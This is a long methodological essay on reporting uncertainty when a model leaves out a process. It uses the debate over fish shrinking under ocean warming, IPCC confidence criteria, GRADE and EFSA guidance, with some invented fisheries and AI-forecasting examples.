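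Cheung and colleagues ran a hindcast for 1959 to 2004, in which the model's shifts in range and abundance agreed significantly with observations from the Bering Sea and the waters around the UK. This is evidence about where fish go, but hardly about why they stop growing. They also compared the growth equation with data on Atlantic cod from colder and warmer places, and on North Sea haddock. In both species, maximum size fell more steeply as temperature rose than the equation predicted. This supports the direction of the projection, but does little to show that oxygen is the cause, because any theory in which fish stay smaller in warm water predicts the same pattern. The two Earth system models gave similar results in most areas where fish shrank, but their agreement is not evidence about the fish model's biology, because both supplied data to the same fish model.

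The paper acknowledged that its model did not let fish adapt, left out the effects of predators and prey on one another, and assumed there was always enough food. Cheung and colleagues argued that there was little evidence that fish would adapt enough to compensate completely for warming. That is a fair defence of the forecast's direction but a weaker defence of its size, because even partial compensation would make the figures too high.

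### The charge of overconfidence and the objection about gills

Brander, Neuheimer and colleagues (2013), in *Overconfidence in model projections*, used the shrinking-fish paper as an example of a wider problem. Prominent journals were publishing alarming projections about the sea, some of doubtful reliability, and news media were repeating them. Brander and colleagues welcomed public attention to the decline of marine ecosystems, but wanted authors to present the uncertainties from models and data in full, and journals to require it.

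In *How to make progress in projecting climate change impacts*, Cheung, Pauly and Sarmiento (2013) replied that they had used published and reproducible methods, that their results agreed with observations, and that they had stated their key assumptions and uncertainties. They also argued that a large literature documents that oxygen limits the growth of fish, and that science advances by building on imperfect models. The reply answers a charge of concealment better than one of overconfidence, because a reader who learns that the model leaves out adaptation still does not know how far to widen the 14–24% range, and the paper gave no number for that.

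Lefevre, Mckenzie and Nilsson (2017) then challenged the mechanism itself in *Models projecting the fate of fish populations under climate change*. They argued that gills are folded surfaces, so the geometry of a sphere does not constrain them and their area can grow in direct proportion to body mass. In their view, fish grow the gills that their metabolism requires, so gill area does not set the limit on metabolism. They also rejected the model's treatment of the energy a fish needs to maintain itself. They accepted that some fish may become smaller, but held that reliable predictions would need a different explanation.

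In their reply, *Sound physiological knowledge and principles in modeling shrinking of fishes*, Pauly and Cheung agreed that gills are folded. But they argued that gills can expand only in height and width, not in depth, because water leaving one layer of gill plates has so little oxygen left that a second layer behind it would be useless. They also cited an experiment in which removing about 30% of the gill area of rainbow trout reduced their oxygen uptake by 27%. This shows that losing gill area reduces the oxygen supply, but not that intact gills are what stops a fish from growing.

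Lefevre and colleagues suggested that a higher value of *a* would have weakened the projected effect. Pauly and Cheung showed that, in their equation, a higher *a* strengthens the effect. The table gives the loss of maximum weight when *H*/*k* falls by 5%.

| Value of *a* | Exponent on *H*/*k* | Loss of maximum weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 23% |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 40% |
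| 0.95 | 20 | 64% |

Pauly and Cheung reran the growth model for 754 species. With *a* fixed at 0.7, the median loss was 13.9% per degree of warming. With values from 0.7 for small species to 0.9 for large ones, it was 24.9%. They took this as a sign that the original projection was conservative. It is at least as much a sign that the size of the effect depends heavily on *a*, which varies between species. Rerunning the model also cannot show whether the equation is right, because every run contains the disputed mechanism.

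In the original paper, average seabed warming was at most 0.038°C per decade in any ocean, or about 0.2°C by 2050. At 13.9% per degree, that would reduce maximum weight by less than 3%. Most of the paper's median 10% reduction would then have to come from falling oxygen, or from species whose habitat warms much faster than average.

### Tests of the gill mechanism since 2024

The most direct test so far is a laboratory experiment by Lonthair, Wegner and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller body size under warming is not due to gill-oxygen limitation*. They raised brook trout for eight months at 15°C, close to the best temperature for growth, and at 20°C. Both groups started at an average of 2.6 grams. The cooler group reached 203 grams and the warmer group only 78, so warming reduced growth. They also measured how gill area and oxygen use rose with body mass. The table gives the exponents, where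 1 means an increase in direct proportion to mass.

| Measurement | At 15°C | At 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Gill surface area | 0.969 | 0.976 |
| Maximum oxygen use | 0.943 | 0.882 |
| Resting oxygen use | 0.872 | 0.830 |

Gill area grew almost in proportion to body weight, and neither exponent differed significantly from 1. The fish in warm water were smaller, but apparently not because they had too little gill area. If *a* is exactly 1, the growth equation reduces to d*W*/d*t* = (*H* − *k*)*W*, which has no maximum weight, so something other than gill area must stop the fish from growing. Lonthair and colleagues concluded that gill limitation is unlikely to be a universal explanation and advised caution with projections of fishery yields that depend on it.

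The experiment also shows how much the length of a test can matter. Resting oxygen use, corrected for body mass, was higher in the warm tanks after three months, but not after two weeks or six months. A team that had stopped at three months might have reported a lasting rise in metabolism.

In *Testing mechanistic theories must be based on correct interpretations*, Pauly and Müller (2024) argued that the theory predicts exactly these results. They wrote that it has always assumed that gill area and oxygen use rise at about the same rate, with random deviations either way. They also objected that young fish keep using oxygen for growth after a day without food, which inflates the resting measurements for small fish. Lonthair and colleagues responded that the confidence intervals for gill area and resting oxygen use did not overlap at either temperature. They added that Pauly had written in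 2021 that gills able to keep pace with the body would "eviscerate" the theory.

Lonthair and colleagues have the stronger argument. The complaint about fasting affects the exponents for oxygen use, but the exponent closest to 1 is the one for gill area. Equal rates of increase do not support the theory over its rival, because physiologists who think that gills grow to meet demand expect them too. A narrower defence of the theory is still possible, because Pauly and Cheung had argued earlier that gills grow quickly in small fish and fall behind later, and the trout were still far from the largest sizes that fish reach. However, both groups ended the experiment above 50 grams, the weight at which the species usually begins to mature.

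Other recent work complicates both sides. In *Hyperoxia disproportionally benefits the aerobic performance of large fish at elevated temperature*, Kuchenmüller, Hoots and Clark (2024) found that extra oxygen in warm water improved aerobic performance most in large fish. That fits some form of oxygen limitation, but aerobic performance is not growth, and the bottleneck could be in the heart or blood rather than the gills. *Mixed Support for the Temperature‐Size Rule in Wild Freshwater Fishes* (2026) provides a natural analogue, with data on 1.4 million fish of seven species from 2,704 lakes. Fish in warmer lakes typically grew faster when young and matured earlier, but this seldom led to a smaller maximum size, so for those species even the direction of warming's effect on maximum size is in doubt.

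The dispute continues. Pauly and Müller (2026) defend the theory in a book, *Breathing Water in a Warming World*, and devote a chapter to objections. In the foreword, the marine biologist Mark Butler writes that teams around the world, including his own, are testing the theory. Its claims now deserve different levels of confidence. There is a good deal of evidence that many fish have become smaller as waters warmed. *Impacts of ocean warming on fish size reductions* cites declines of 5–29% in maximum size over recent decades, although the lakes show that the pattern is not general. The claim that gills are the cause is much weaker than it was in 2012. The figure of 14–24% depends partly on that claim, so it has lost support too. If something other than gills limits growth, the true shrinkage could be smaller or larger.

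### The general case against long projections

Planque's objection would apply even if biologists settled the question of gills. The essay argues that no improvement in models will make the state of a marine ecosystem predictable several decades ahead, and gives seven reasons:

- Chance events, such as a shoal taking a new migration route, can change what follows.
- Some ecosystems may be chaotic, so that small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless.
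- Living things create new possibilities. An introduced species becomes prey, predator and host, and nobody can list the consequences in advance.
- The past contains only a tiny sample of what could happen. Seventy-five distinct events can combine in more ways than there have been simple events since the universe began.
- Abrupt changes are common. A comb jelly from elsewhere spread explosively in the Black Sea, and red king crab did the same in the Barents Sea.
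- An ecosystem may be too complex for any simpler model to reproduce its behaviour.
- Effects measured in individuals often change or disappear at the scale of an ecosystem.

The third and fourth reasons are the most serious for a confidence label, because they concern processes that do not exist yet or that nobody has noticed. They also weaken hindcasts, because an ecosystem may work differently in 2080 than it did in 1980. Planque's example is ocean acidification. A few decades earlier, modellers had ignored how sea creatures build shells, which may be central to future models. Planque thinks adding detail does not solve the problem, because each new component brings its own assumptions and uncertain numbers.

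These arguments count against some findings much more than others. We can forecast that London will be warmer in July 2060 than in January 2060, even though we can't forecast the weather on a particular day. Chance and chaos prevent us from predicting a precise trajectory, but we may still be able to predict averages under a strong, steady pressure. Similarly, the vast number of possible ecosystems matters less when forecasting total biomass, because a great many of them could have nearly the same total. Planque concedes part of this, accepting that large ecosystem models can indicate the direction in which parts of a system may respond and describe the trade-offs between management options.

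In practice, a government that refuses to use projections still has to set fishing rules, and it will usually assume, without saying so, that the future will resemble the present. Planque's arguments also count against that assumption. In their 2016 paper on building confidence, Cheung and colleagues proposed starting with an ensemble of the available models, informed by observations. This is a reasonable way to replace the unstated assumption with an explicit forecast, provided that nobody mistakes the spread of the ensemble for the whole uncertainty.

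Neither answer deals with novelty. For that, Planque's two proposals are more useful than the paper's pessimistic title. One is to measure how quickly a model's errors grow as its projections extend further ahead, and to stop projecting where the errors become too large. The other is to work out what can happen, rather than predict what will, using a few firm limits on how ecosystems are built or how fast they can change. For example, a newly arrived species may rearrange a food web in ways that no model includes, but the fish in that web still can't eat more than the sea produces.

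## Choose a confidence label, a probability or neither

In the IPCC's 2010 guidance note, Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six situations, from A, where an author can assign neither a confidence label nor a probability, to F, where the author can publish a full probability distribution. They ask authors to choose the language that gives readers as much information as the evidence allows. Leaving a key process out of the model usually moves a finding closer to A.

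### Criteria A to F

The table gives two invented statements for each criterion. The AI statements use the earlier example of an 8-hour time horizon that doubles every six months.

| Criterion | What the author knows | Fisheries statement | AI statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or its governing processes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evolution of heat tolerance may offset some of the biomass loss by 2100 (limited evidence, low agreement). | The doubling time may shorten or lengthen after 2030 (limited evidence, low agreement). |
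| B | The direction, but not the size | Biomass in the northern sea will be lower in the 2090s than in the 1990s (medium confidence). | The time horizon will be longer in 2030 than in 2026 (very high confidence). |
| C | The order of magnitude | The loss will be tens of thousands of tonnes, not thousands (medium confidence, if fishing effort stays constant). | In two years the time horizon will be about a hundred hours, not ten or a thousand (medium confidence, if computing power keeps growing). |
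| D | A range | Biomass will likely fall by 5–15%. | A sixteenfold increase will likely take 19–28 months. |
| E | The probability of an event | The spawning stock will very likely stay above its safe limit for the next two years. | A sixteenfold increase will very likely arrive within 30 months. |
| F | A full probability distribution | Next year's catch potential has a 5% chance of being below 80,000 tonnes, a 50% chance of being below 100,000 and a 95% chance of being below 130,000. | A sixteenfold increase has a 10% chance of arriving within 19 months, a 50% chance within 24 and a 90% chance within 30. |

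Criterion A matters most for missing processes. It applies when the processes that determine a variable are poorly known or "not amenable to measurement". Authors should then assign no confidence level, not even "very low". Instead, they should report the terms for evidence and agreement, and explain what governs the variable and which indicators to watch. For the fish, they would explain how much of the variation in heat tolerance is inherited, how many generations will pass by 2100 and how strongly warming favours tolerant individuals. For the AI trend, they would explain that the doubling time might shorten if AI systems took over more of the research, or lengthen if computing power became scarce.

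"Very low confidence" is easy to confuse with having no confidence level. "Very low confidence" means that the authors examined the support for a finding and judged it poor. Under criterion A, a finding has no confidence level because nobody understands the process well enough to assign one.

Under B and C, authors assign a confidence level if they can and otherwise report only the evidence and agreement. Under D, they give the range a probability if they can and otherwise only a confidence level. They should also explain what sets the ends of the range, estimate the role of structural uncertainty and, where appropriate, give the probability of values outside the range. In the fisheries statement, the 5% end comes from the largest plausible gain from species arriving from warmer water, so the author should name those arrivals. Under E and F, authors should have high or very high confidence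 in the probabilities. They should also describe the tails, the improbable outcomes at either end, because these can still do great damage.

Forecasts for the same stock can meet different criteria depending on the time horizon. A fisheries scientist might publish a probability distribution for next year's catch, a range for the 2040s and only a direction of change for the 2090s, because evolution and new arrivals have little time to affect the stock in one year but more over several decades.

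### Three restrictions on labels and probabilities

A probability given without a confidence level implies at least high confidence. Suppose that authors call a 10% decline "very likely" because nearly all their model runs show one, but acknowledge in their traceable account that evolution could halve the loss. "Very likely" on its own would then imply more confidence than the account supports. The authors can either widen the probability range to allow for evolution or add a lower confidence level.

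The guidance is not entirely clear on whether the second remedy is allowed. Criteria E and F require high confidence for a probability, but another paragraph says only that authors need not mention confidence when it is high, which implies that they may publish a probability when confidence is lower. IPCC authors have followed the looser reading. For example, the Fifth Assessment called a climate sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", with medium confidence.

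Restricting low-confidence findings to matters of major concern keeps a report from filling up with weakly supported statements that readers don't need. The collapse of a stock that feeds a coastal region would qualify, even on weak evidence, but a 2% change in the average weight of an unfished species probably would not.

The ban on using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance also has a mathematical justification. Suppose authors have no idea whether evolution will offset less than a quarter of a decline, between a quarter and a half, between a half and three quarters, or more. If they call each of the four outcomes "about as likely as not", they give each a probability of at least 33%. The total is then at least 132%, but the four probabilities must add up to 100%.

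### Whether criterion A covers a known process that the model omits

Criterion A concerns how poorly specialists understand the processes that determine the variable in the world, so leaving a well-understood process out of a model does not meet it. The Baltic sprat model left out cod, but biologists could estimate how many sprat the cod eat from cod numbers and the contents of cod stomachs. An author can add that estimate to the projection and use criterion C or D. If criterion A covered such cases, a modeller could avoid a poor grade by leaving a process out.

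The phrase "not amenable to measurement" is harder to apply. A workable reading is that criterion A applies when nobody can measure enough about the process to bound its effect on the finding. A strict reading would cover every projection for 2100, because nobody can measure the ocean of 2100, and the other five criteria would never apply to the distant future. Mastrandrea and colleagues cannot have meant that, since they accept model runs and expert judgement as sources of probabilities.

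On this reading, the answer depends on the finding as well as the process. Suppose that a model with fixed heat tolerance projects a 15% fall in biomass, and that evolution can cancel some of the loss but not reverse it. "Biomass will fall" holds however fast the fish evolve, so an author can grade it under criterion B. "Biomass will fall by at least 10%" holds only if evolution cancels no more than a third of the loss. If specialists can show that cancelling more than a third is implausible, the author can grade that finding too. If they cannot say, criterion A applies to the size of the decline but not to its direction.

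A forecaster can divide research feedback in AI in the same way. Timed trials of programmers measure one part of the feedback, but not its overall effect on AI research, especially for systems that do not yet exist. The forecaster may therefore be able to bound the effect over the next year but still have to use criterion A for the doubling time in 2032.

### Four ways to report the finding

When a model omits a process that could change the answer, the criteria leave the author some choice about what to publish. The author can withhold the confidence label, publish the finding with low confidence, give a probability that accounts for the omission, or describe the possibilities without ranking them.

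Withholding the label is the most honest choice when any grade would be a guess. The terms for evidence and agreement also give readers information that a grade hides. "Limited evidence, high agreement" describes specialists who share a view that few people have tested, while "medium evidence, low agreement" describes an ongoing dispute. But readers can easily overlook a finding without a label, and a summary may omit it. People who build levees or set quotas must still choose a number, and they may take it from the most closely related finding that has a label, even if that finding leaves out the process they should worry about.

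A low-confidence label lets a report include a serious possibility that has weak support, and it works best when authors separate the cause from the effect. A forecaster might have high confidence that AI progress would speed up if AI systems could do nearly all AI research, but low confidence in any particular date for that. The label describes how well a finding is supported, and the opposite finding may have equally weak support. Readers may wrongly take "low confidence that the stock will collapse" to mean that it probably won't.

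A probability that includes the omission is the most useful for decisions. Take the earlier conditional finding, whose overall chance was between 54% and 94%, and suppose that it concerns a decline in biomass that evolution might reduce. If specialists judge that the decline would have a 30–60% chance in the 40% case where evolution is not negligible, the overall chance narrows to

0.54 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% at the lower end, and 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% at the upper end.

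The authors can now call the decline "likely". The best argument for doing so is that a minister who receives only the conditional finding has to decide how much to discount it, despite knowing less about fish than the specialists. The argument against is that 66–78% looks like a measurement, although its width depends on two numbers that nobody measured. Authors who choose this option should publish those two numbers so that others can replace them.

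The remaining option is to describe the possibilities and what would lead to each, without saying which is most probable. This suits a process that could push the outcome either way, and it can help a decision-maker find a policy that works in every case. For example, a quota that changes after each stock survey will work tolerably well whether or not the fish adapt. A list of possibilities is much less useful for deciding how much money to spend on each. Readers may also rank the possibilities themselves, perhaps by assuming the middle one is the forecast. If the authors think one possibility is more probable than the rest, they withhold information the reader needs by not saying so.

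Authors can combine these options. An AI forecaster could give a probability that the time horizon will increase sixteenfold within 30 months, and describe possibilities for the ten years after that without ranking them.

### What confidence and likelihood mean together

When authors use both scales in one sentence, it can be unclear what the confidence label describes. The Fifth Assessment made three statements about equilibrium climate sensitivity:

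- It is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

The labels seem to show that the evidence is weaker for very high values, but two claims about those values can have different labels. If there is at least a 66% chance of a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, there is at most about a one in three chance of a value above 6°C. This follows from the first statement, so it should also have high confidence. The third statement, which is also about values above 6°C, has medium confidence.

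A 2018 proposal in *Climatic Change* removes the conflict by attaching confidence to the probability instead of the outcome. The Fifth Assessment could then have reported high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most one in three, and medium confidence that it is at most one in ten. The wider claim deserves more confidence because more of the evidence supports it. Each confidence level has its own set of probability distributions, and the set for high confidence contains the set for medium. The lowest and highest probabilities that a set gives for an outcome form the range to report at that level. A group of findings is consistent if some series of nested sets produces all of them.

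This helps when a model leaves out a process. For example, authors might judge a fall in biomass of at least 10% very likely if evolution is negligible, likely if evolution may cancel up to a fifth of the loss, and more likely than not if it may cancel up to a third. Under the proposal, they could publish all three probabilities, with low, medium and high confidence respectively. Or they could publish only the last, without a confidence label, because they have widened the probability range until their confidence in it is high. If they have to widen it all the way to 0–100%, readers learn nothing from it, and criterion A applies again.

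*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a direct reply to the proposal, argues that the IPCC could not implement the model coherently and that adopting it could make communication unclear or even misleading. The model is at least difficult to use in practice. Its nested sets show whether several labels are consistent, but authors still have to decide how much wider a probability range must be to justify the next level of confidence. Readers who see three probability ranges for one decline may also choose the one that suits them.

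A different problem concerns the probabilities themselves. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that they come from two kinds of statistics. A classical 90% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value 90% of the time in the long run. A Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand. For the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, the Sixth Assessment used both kinds:

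| Study | 5–95% range |
|---|---|
| Ribes and others (Bayesian) | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and others (classical) | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Haustein and others | 0.94–1.22°C |
| IPCC range | 0.8–1.3°C ("likely") |

The IPCC took the smallest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered all three. Because the result is neither a classical nor a Bayesian interval, Dethier interprets a likelihood term as a "thin" score, which shows how compatible a finding is with the evidence according to the best method available. Authors can compare such scores across studies that use different methods, but they are harder to use in decisions. A fisheries manager who multiplies a 66% chance of a decline by the value of the lost catch is treating the score as a true probability, and needs some reason to think the two are close.

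Dethier also suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they are reasonably certain that allowing for an omission would weaken the support for a finding. If they do not know how it would affect the support, they should keep the likelihood and express the doubt through the confidence label. The IPCC lowered the likelihood in its Fifth Assessment. Two studies implied that warming from greenhouse gases over 1951–2010 was "very likely" in the range 0.5–1.3°C, but the IPCC reported that range as "likely" to allow for other sources of uncertainty. Dethier accepts that IPCC authors do not always follow this pattern.

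The suggestion is good but easy to misapply, because an omission whose effect on the fish is unknown can still have a predictable effect on the finding. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of a decline between 12% and 18%, with normally distributed errors, and an omitted change in fishing is equally likely to add 3 percentage points to the decline or subtract 3 from it. The chance of a decline in that range then drops to about 50%, even though nobody knows whether the change will make the decline larger or smaller. The authors should lower the likelihood they gave for that range. They can keep the likelihood they gave for "biomass will fall", because its probability hardly changes.

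Each omission should also count against a finding only once. If authors lower "very likely" to "likely" because the model leaves out evolution, and then add "medium confidence" for the same reason, readers will discount the finding twice.

### How health researchers rate evidence from models

Health researchers face a similar choice when no trial can measure a long-term effect. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2020) explains how to apply GRADE to models.

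The GRADE guidelines ask researchers to first describe the ideal model for the real problem and then compare existing models with it. This makes omissions easier to notice. A modeller who first describes how a warming ocean affects fish will probably think of evolution, whereas one who starts from the available data may never do so. Differences between the actual and ideal models count as indirectness, which can lower the rating. A poor understanding of the system can also lower the rating if it makes indirectness hard to judge, whereas criterion A of the IPCC guidance would remove the rating altogether.

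GRADE also caps the overall rating for a model's inputs at the lowest rating for any input that strongly affects the result. If a fish projection depends heavily on growth rates and the evidence on growth is poor, excellent temperature data cannot raise the overall rating. Researchers find the important inputs by varying them, but a missing process has no input to vary. They can instead treat the omission as an input that the modeller has set to zero, such as the rate of evolution. If a plausible rate would overturn the finding, the evidence for setting the rate to zero should limit the overall rating, as it would for any other important input.

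An omission can strengthen a finding. Brozek and colleagues consider a model that leaves out something favourable to a treatment but still shows a benefit. They think this could raise the rating in theory, though they were still discussing whether a real example exists. A fish model could be one. If it projects a decline even with ample prey in deeper water, leaving out prey scarcity supports the claim that biomass will fall, but casts doubt on the size of the fall. Similarly, an AI trend that leaves out strengthening research feedback supports a claim that the time horizon will grow by at least some amount.

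As of 2020, Brozek and colleagues had not yet developed GRADE methods for combining ratings from several models. They did warn against counting one model more than once when different teams had run it with different inputs.

The IPCC may move towards a similar approach for some topics. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues object that confidence statements often depend on expert judgement instead of a repeatable process. They recommend basing them on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the relevant studies by a fixed method. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author. Their framework covers the measured effects of past policies, so it helps less with a process nobody has measured.

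### How food-safety assessors report what they cannot calculate

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, takes nearly the opposite position to criterion A. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) hold that specialists can in theory give a probability for any well-defined question. They want assessors to include as many sources of uncertainty as possible in that probability, because words such as "some concern" are ambiguous. Assessors can also give a probability for a conclusion in words because, as EFSA's tutorial *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance* explains, any well-defined conclusion answers a yes/no question.

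Assessors first list every source of uncertainty and mark which ones their calculation already includes. They then revise the probability to allow for the rest. They need only judge how far the true answer might be from their model's result, since imagining every alternative model would be impossible. Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to stay too close to the first number, and suggest asking what could justify a larger adjustment.

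Assessors may still be unable to quantify some sources of uncertainty. Their probability is then conditional on what they assume about those sources, and they must state the assumption. If they don't, readers will usually assume the effect is zero. The assessors also describe each source, where it enters the assessment, why they could not quantify it and what might reduce it.

Under EFSA's rule, assessors describing an effect they left out of the probability may not use words such as "minor", "large" or "unlikely". An assessor who calls an effect minor has already judged its size, and should include it in the probability, at least roughly. This is the most useful rule in any of the three systems for dealing with a missing process. Authors often write that a model leaves out evolution but that the effect is probably small. Under this rule, they would have to either delete "probably small"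 or replace it with a figure, such as a 90% chance that evolution offsets less than a fifth of the loss.

Assessors may describe how an unquantified source affects the result, but not by how much. The direction alone can still bound a probability. Suppose a model puts 90% of the probability on a decline between 12% and 18%, with 5% on each side, and evolution can only make the decline smaller. If the rest of the model is sound, the chance of a decline greater than 18% is at most 5%. The chance of a decline smaller than 12% is at least 5% and could be far higher. An assessor who knows only the direction of an omitted effect can therefore publish the upper limit on the chance of a large decline, which may matter most to a manager worried about collapse.

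EFSA's approach is weaker on processes that nobody has thought of. Benford and colleagues reason that every scientific assessment has this limitation, so assessors need not repeat it in each report. That is reasonable for a food additive that regulators can review again in a few years. But unforeseen processes have more time to affect the outcome over 75 years of ocean warming or several years of rapid change in AI, and the people who use the forecast are unlikely to see a general warning in a guidance document.

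The IPCC and EFSA rules differ most on a process that specialists can name but have not measured. EFSA's default seems better when the specialists can defend a bound, even a wide one, because withholding it leaves readers to invent their own. Criterion A is better when the specialists would be inventing the bound too. To find out which case they are in, authors can follow EFSA's ban on words of size and try to describe the missing process without calling its effect large or small. If they keep wanting to say "small", they have a judgement about the size and should put a number on it. If they can leave the size out without feeling that they have withheld anything, they should assign no confidence level.

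### Decision table

The first row that fits a finding shows how to report it.

| What the author can say | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The finding has no clear date, place or measure. | Nothing until the author has restated it. | "AI progress will accelerate" |
| The missing process could not overturn the finding, even at its largest plausible effect. | The confidence label or probability that the other evidence supports. | A sixteenfold longer time horizon within 30 months is very likely. |
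| The process could overturn the finding, but specialists can bound its effect. | A range or probability that includes the effect, with the bound and the reasons for it. | Biomass will likely fall by 5–15%, allowing for species that arrive from warmer water. |
| Only the direction of the effect is clear. | A confidence label for any part that survives, a one-sided limit, and a conditional finding for the size. | A decline greater than 18% has at most a 5% chance. If heat tolerance does not evolve, the decline will be 12–18%. |
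| The author can judge the support for the finding, but it is weak. | Low or very low confidence if the matter is of major concern, with the reason for including it. Otherwise, leave the finding out. | The region's main food stock will collapse before 2050 (low confidence). |
| Nobody can bound the effect or judge the support. | No confidence level. Report evidence and agreement, and describe the possibilities and their causes without ranking them. | The doubling time may shorten or lengthen after 2030 (limited evidence, low agreement). |

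## Widen a numerical range for what the model omits

An author who can bound the effect of a missing process still has to decide how far to widen the model's range. They can lower the probability they assign to the range, add a discrepancy term, allow for the chance that the whole argument fails, or publish a second range elicited from experts.

The earlier invented fish projection, used here to compare the methods, leaves out evolution and gives a 90% chance that biomass will fall by 12% to 18%. Its errors are normally distributed around a 15% fall, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points.

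### Lower the probability attached to the range

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment used this method for global temperature. In *Long-term Climate Change*, Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) took one run from each climate model and calculated a 5–95% range as the average plus or minus 1.64 standard deviations across the models. They reported that range as "likely" rather than "very likely".

They chose the lower label partly because the set of models was not designed to explore the full uncertainty, so its spread did not give probabilities for the real climate. However, other evidence about how strongly the climate responds to rising carbon dioxide gave a likely range similar to the models' 5–95% range. The lower label also allowed for uncertainty about forcing, the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences. A table note from the same assessment, reproduced by GreenFacts, gives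 a broader reason, "additional uncertainties or different levels of confidence in models".

In a normal distribution, the 5–95% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, and the 17–83% range extends 0.954. If a range that the model treats as 5–95% is really 17–83%, the true standard deviation is larger by a factor of

1.645 / 0.954 = 1.72

The full 5–95% range is therefore 1.72 times as wide. For the fish, it becomes 9.8% to 20.2%. The table applies the same calculation to the temperature ranges for 2081–2100, relative to 1986–2005. The IPCC did not publish the last column.

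| Emissions scenario | Range reported as "likely" | Implied 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (RCP2.6) | 0.3–1.7°C | −0.2–2.2°C |
| Medium (RCP4.5) | 1.1–2.6°C | 0.6–3.1°C |
| Higher (RCP6.0) | 1.4–3.1°C | 0.8–3.7°C |
| Very high (RCP8.5) | 2.6–4.8°C | 1.8–5.6°C |

The factor of 1.72 assumes that "likely" means exactly 66%. A 2019 IPCC special report defines a likely range as 17–83%, but the word alone covers any probability from 66% upwards. If the author thinks the range has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, the factor is only 1.28.

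Lowering the label allows for more unmodelled error than it may seem to. It roughly triples the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which is equivalent to adding an independent error with a standard deviation 1.4 times the model's own. An author should check whether they believe the unmodelled error is that large.

For a forecast of how long something will take, it makes more sense to widen the range by a ratio than by a number of months. In the earlier AI example, the forecast time for a sixteenfold increase in time horizon had a median of 24 months and an 80% range of 19 to 30 months. Treating that range as the 17th to 83rd percentiles multiplies its width on a logarithmic scale by 1.34, which gives a new 80% range of about 18 to 32 months.

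The method's main weakness is that it uses no information about the missing process. It keeps the fish projection centred on 15% and makes a decline of more than 18% more probable, although evolution can only make the decline smaller. The 9% decline from the earlier example, in which evolution offset 40% of the loss, still falls outside the wider range. The allowance also depends on how far the models disagree, so an ensemble whose models agree closely because they all share the omission gets the smallest allowance. In the very low emissions scenario, the lower end of the implied range is cooler than 1986–2005, which is hard to believe because the world has warmed since then.

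Collins and colleagues applied the rule only to global average temperature, and described the result as an expert assessment and "not probabilistic". They had high confidence in this assessment for the end of the century but only medium confidence for the middle. A fisheries scientist who uses the same rule will rarely have independent evidence as good as theirs.

When an omitted process pushes a forecast mainly one way, a lopsided range is better than a symmetrical one. The IPCC's likely ranges for warming left out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and ocean would absorb in a warmer world, because the simulations took the concentration of carbon dioxide as given. When 11 models calculated the concentration from the highest emissions scenario, average warming by 2100 was 0.2°C greater, and the change in individual models ranged from −0.4°C to +0.9°C. The IPCC's earlier Fourth Assessment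 had allowed for this feedback with a range from 40% below the model average to 60% above it, which would be 1.8°C to 4.8°C for a model average of 3°C.

### Add a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that modellers should estimate the discrepancy along with the model's parameters. In the notation of O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, an observation *z* under conditions *x* is

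*z* = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

where *η* is the model, *θ* its parameters, *δ* the discrepancy term and *ε* measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave *δ* a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, with an average of zero. The discrepancy can then vary with the conditions without taking a fixed shape. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, gives a fuller version in which an unknown constant also multiplies the model's output.

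Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed what happens without the term, using an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. In the model, work is *βx*, where *x* is effort and *β* is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction wastes more of the effort as the machine works harder, so the real output is

0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*)

Friction is the missing process. Fitting the model to simulated observations gives the following estimates of *β*, with standard deviations in brackets.

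| Effort covered by the data | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

The true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations between 0.1 and 4, and more than six away with 91. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, because the fit still lowers *β* to compensate for friction.

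The predictions get worse outside the data. The next table uses the estimate from 91 observations between 0.1 and 4.

| Effort | Predicted work (standard deviation) | True work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, inside the data | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.91 |
| 6, outside | 3.43 (0.07) | 3.00 |
| 20, far outside | 11.4 (0.2) | 6.5 |

At an effort of 20, the prediction is about 75% too high, but its standard deviation is only 2% of the predicted value. A projection to 2100 resembles the last row more than the first.

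Adding a discrepancy term, *δ*, with an average of zero solves part of the problem. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations. The estimate of *β* still misses the true value, but it becomes much less certain, which is an improvement. The prediction is acceptable at an effort of 6 but gets worse farther from the data, because the observations contain no information about *δ* there.

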